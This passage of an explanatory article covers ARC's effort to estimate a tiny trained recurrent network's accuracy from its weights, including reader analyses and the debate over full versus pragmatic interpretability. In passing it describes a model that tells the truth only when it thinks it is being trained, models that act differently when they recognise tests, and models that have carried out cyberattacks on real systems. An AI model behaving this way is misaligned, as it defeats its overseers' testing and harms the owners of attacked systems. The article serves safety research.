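Three more neurons build on this pair and receive little from any others:

$$n_6 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - x_t), \qquad n_7 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 - x_t),$$
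$$n_1 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4 + n_6 - n_7 - x_t).$$

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-to-last number out of the maximum, because neuron 2 is one step behind. The terms in neuron 1 combine to leave out the third-to-last number. The table shows all five activations, computed with the rounded weights, as the network reads 3, 1, 5, 2, 4.

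| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, adding the latest number, 4, to the activations of neurons 7, 6 and 1 gives 5, 5 and 4. The maximum of the whole list is 5. It is still 5 without the fourth number but falls to 4 without the third, so the third number must be the largest and the second-largest is 4.

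ARC extended this idea into a handmade network of 22 neurons that, for each of the ten numbers, computes the maximum of the other nine. It is right 99% of the time.

### Why this doesn't explain the trained network

The handmade network shows that this method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. ARC could not match most of the trained network's 16 neurons to neurons in the handmade one. Apart from the five already described, most have strong connections to many others, so small groups are hard to isolate.

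Rounding the weights also introduces errors, which are larger for neurons that combine more inputs. ARC did not work out how these errors affect the answers. This matters because the trained network is wrong on 4.7% of lists and the handmade one on only 1%, so describing an ideal method leaves most of the trained network's errors unexplained. Using the handmade network's accuracy to estimate the trained network's gives an error of 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random lists would give an equally good estimate.

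ARC therefore set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. It expects that a solution will have to combine knowledge of individual neurons with the region-by-region approach and automate most of the work.

### What ablation and curve fitting added

Several readers took up the challenge in the online discussion of the release. Martin Keane tried ablation and found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged accuracy. Ablation often helps researchers decide which components of a larger network to study, but here it showed only that the network uses nearly all of its neurons.

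The five neurons that ARC explained show why the damage spreads. If we set neuron 4 to zero at every step, neuron 2 also stays at zero, because its only inputs are itself and neuron 4. With the rounded weights, neurons 1, 6 and 7 then all compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_t)$, which depends only on the latest number. One ablation has disabled five neurons with different functions, so we can't use the fall in accuracy to tell their effects apart.

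Keane learned more by setting every number in the input to zero except the two largest. The network's accuracy rose to 100% on these inputs, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Its behaviour also became easier to follow. The network seems to encode the answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. However, ordinary lists never contain eight exact zeros, so some of what happens on these inputs may not happen on normal ones.

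Another reader fitted a formula to the recurrent input of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, that is, the part of their input that comes from the previous hidden state. If $M$ is the largest number so far, $S$ is the second-largest and $\delta$ is the number of steps since the largest appeared, the formula for neuron $n$ is

$$a_n(\delta)\,M + b_n(\delta)\max(S, 0).$$

The formula explained 99.2% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.992$), though only about 95% for some subsets of the data. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern. ARC's derivation seems to complete the explanation for three of the neurons. The recurrent input to neuron 7 is the maximum so far, so it should always be $M$. Neuron 6 leaves out the latest number, so its recurrent input should be $S$ when that number is the largest and $M$ otherwise. Neuron 1 should switch from $M$ to $S$ when the largest number appeared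 one step earlier. ARC's published analysis doesn't cover neuron 8, and the formula doesn't show how the network tracks its required output, the position of the second-largest number.

Keane later studied how the whole hidden state moves and found that it follows a spiral whose angle gives the position of the second-largest number. A shift about a quarter as large helps distinguish the second-largest number from the largest. Jacob Hilton, who leads ARC's work on these networks, replied that Keane seemed to be getting close but would need to deduce such patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

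Keane's next step was to replace every ReLU with a multiplication by 1 or 0, which is possible if we know which neurons are active at each step. The update is then linear, and all the steps after the later of the two largest numbers combine into one matrix. Each pair of positions for these two numbers needs its own matrix, so there are 90. Keane found that these matrices are simpler than their size suggests. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94 to 98% of the variation in the scores, and when it comes second, a single direction accounts for 87 to 93%. This describes the network well on simplified inputs. To estimate the description's accuracy, someone would still have to calculate how often the other eight numbers change which neurons are active, and how often that changes the answer.

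### Where the challenge stands

In a later comment, Hilton wrote that he recalled no specific effort on these networks in the previous six months apart from the online discussion. He called the progress there "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to a solution. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented the networks as uninterpreted and recommended matching sampling as a practical intermediate target. No solution from people or AI systems seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

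ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes cumulant propagation, which starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates statistics such as the mean, variance and skew for each layer in turn. For wide networks, it estimates the average output more accurately than sampling does with the same number of arithmetic operations.

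Depth makes this harder. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to improve its methods, and the first full phase used random networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. In *predicting a network without running*, an account from August, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that carefully arranged sampling still gave the best results of any method entrants had explained publicly. According to one team's test, even a perfect version of the standard formulas would have placed about fifth. AI agents ran most of the experiments in the final wave of write-ups, so a shortage of human labour doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

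In the contestant's own tests, the formulas kept their advantage through more layers when the networks were wider. This is discouraging for the 432-parameter network, which has only 16 neurons. That network also reuses the same weights at all ten steps, and training has given those weights a structure that random ones lack. In an overview of the research, a member of ARC acknowledges that the organisation doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying such structure and using it in an estimate. He or she adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

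### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, argues for full explanation in *Returning to ARC*. If we knew why a model performs well on its training data, we could predict when a change in its inputs would make it fail. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is being trained, and tests it recognises as tests would not reveal this.

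Sampling is also a poor way to measure very rare failures. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs and multiply the results to get $10^{-18}$, whereas black-box sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see the catastrophe once.

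Such an explanation might be useless to a human reader. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself, and that an algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. This goal differs from that of most interpretability research, so the small number of neurons people have understood by hand does not directly measure ARC's prospects.

Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but that finding one is probably much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI broadly surpasses people.

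Analysing a finished network may also be hopeless in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn anything from its code except what the program does, and a network's weights could hide its workings in the same way. ARC proposes following the training process and recording each piece of structure as it forms, but it has not yet shown that this works for a trained network like those in AlgZoo.

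Other groups have moved away from full explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change by Anthropic's team, which now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. Another is that models have already misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real systems. Researchers don't need to calculate a model's accuracy from its weights to find out what drove its decision in one of these incidents.

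Partial understanding may also be easier than researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier studies blamed superposition for problems with other, mostly fixable causes. The essay's claim is compatible with the AlgZoo results because it sets a different standard for understanding. Neurons 2 and 4 of the 432-parameter network are about as easy to understand as neurons can be, but knowing what they do has not let researchers calculate how often the network is right.

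The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether the failures that matter will show up in tests. If they will, researchers can check a probe or a partial explanation against real examples and improve it, without explaining the rest of the network. If a failure is too rare to observe, or a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers cannot use examples to show that a partial explanation covers that failure. ARC designed its approach for those cases. The approach has beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, but it has matched sampling on only the two smallest of the three trained recurrent networks that ARC describes in detail, which have 10 and 32 parameters.
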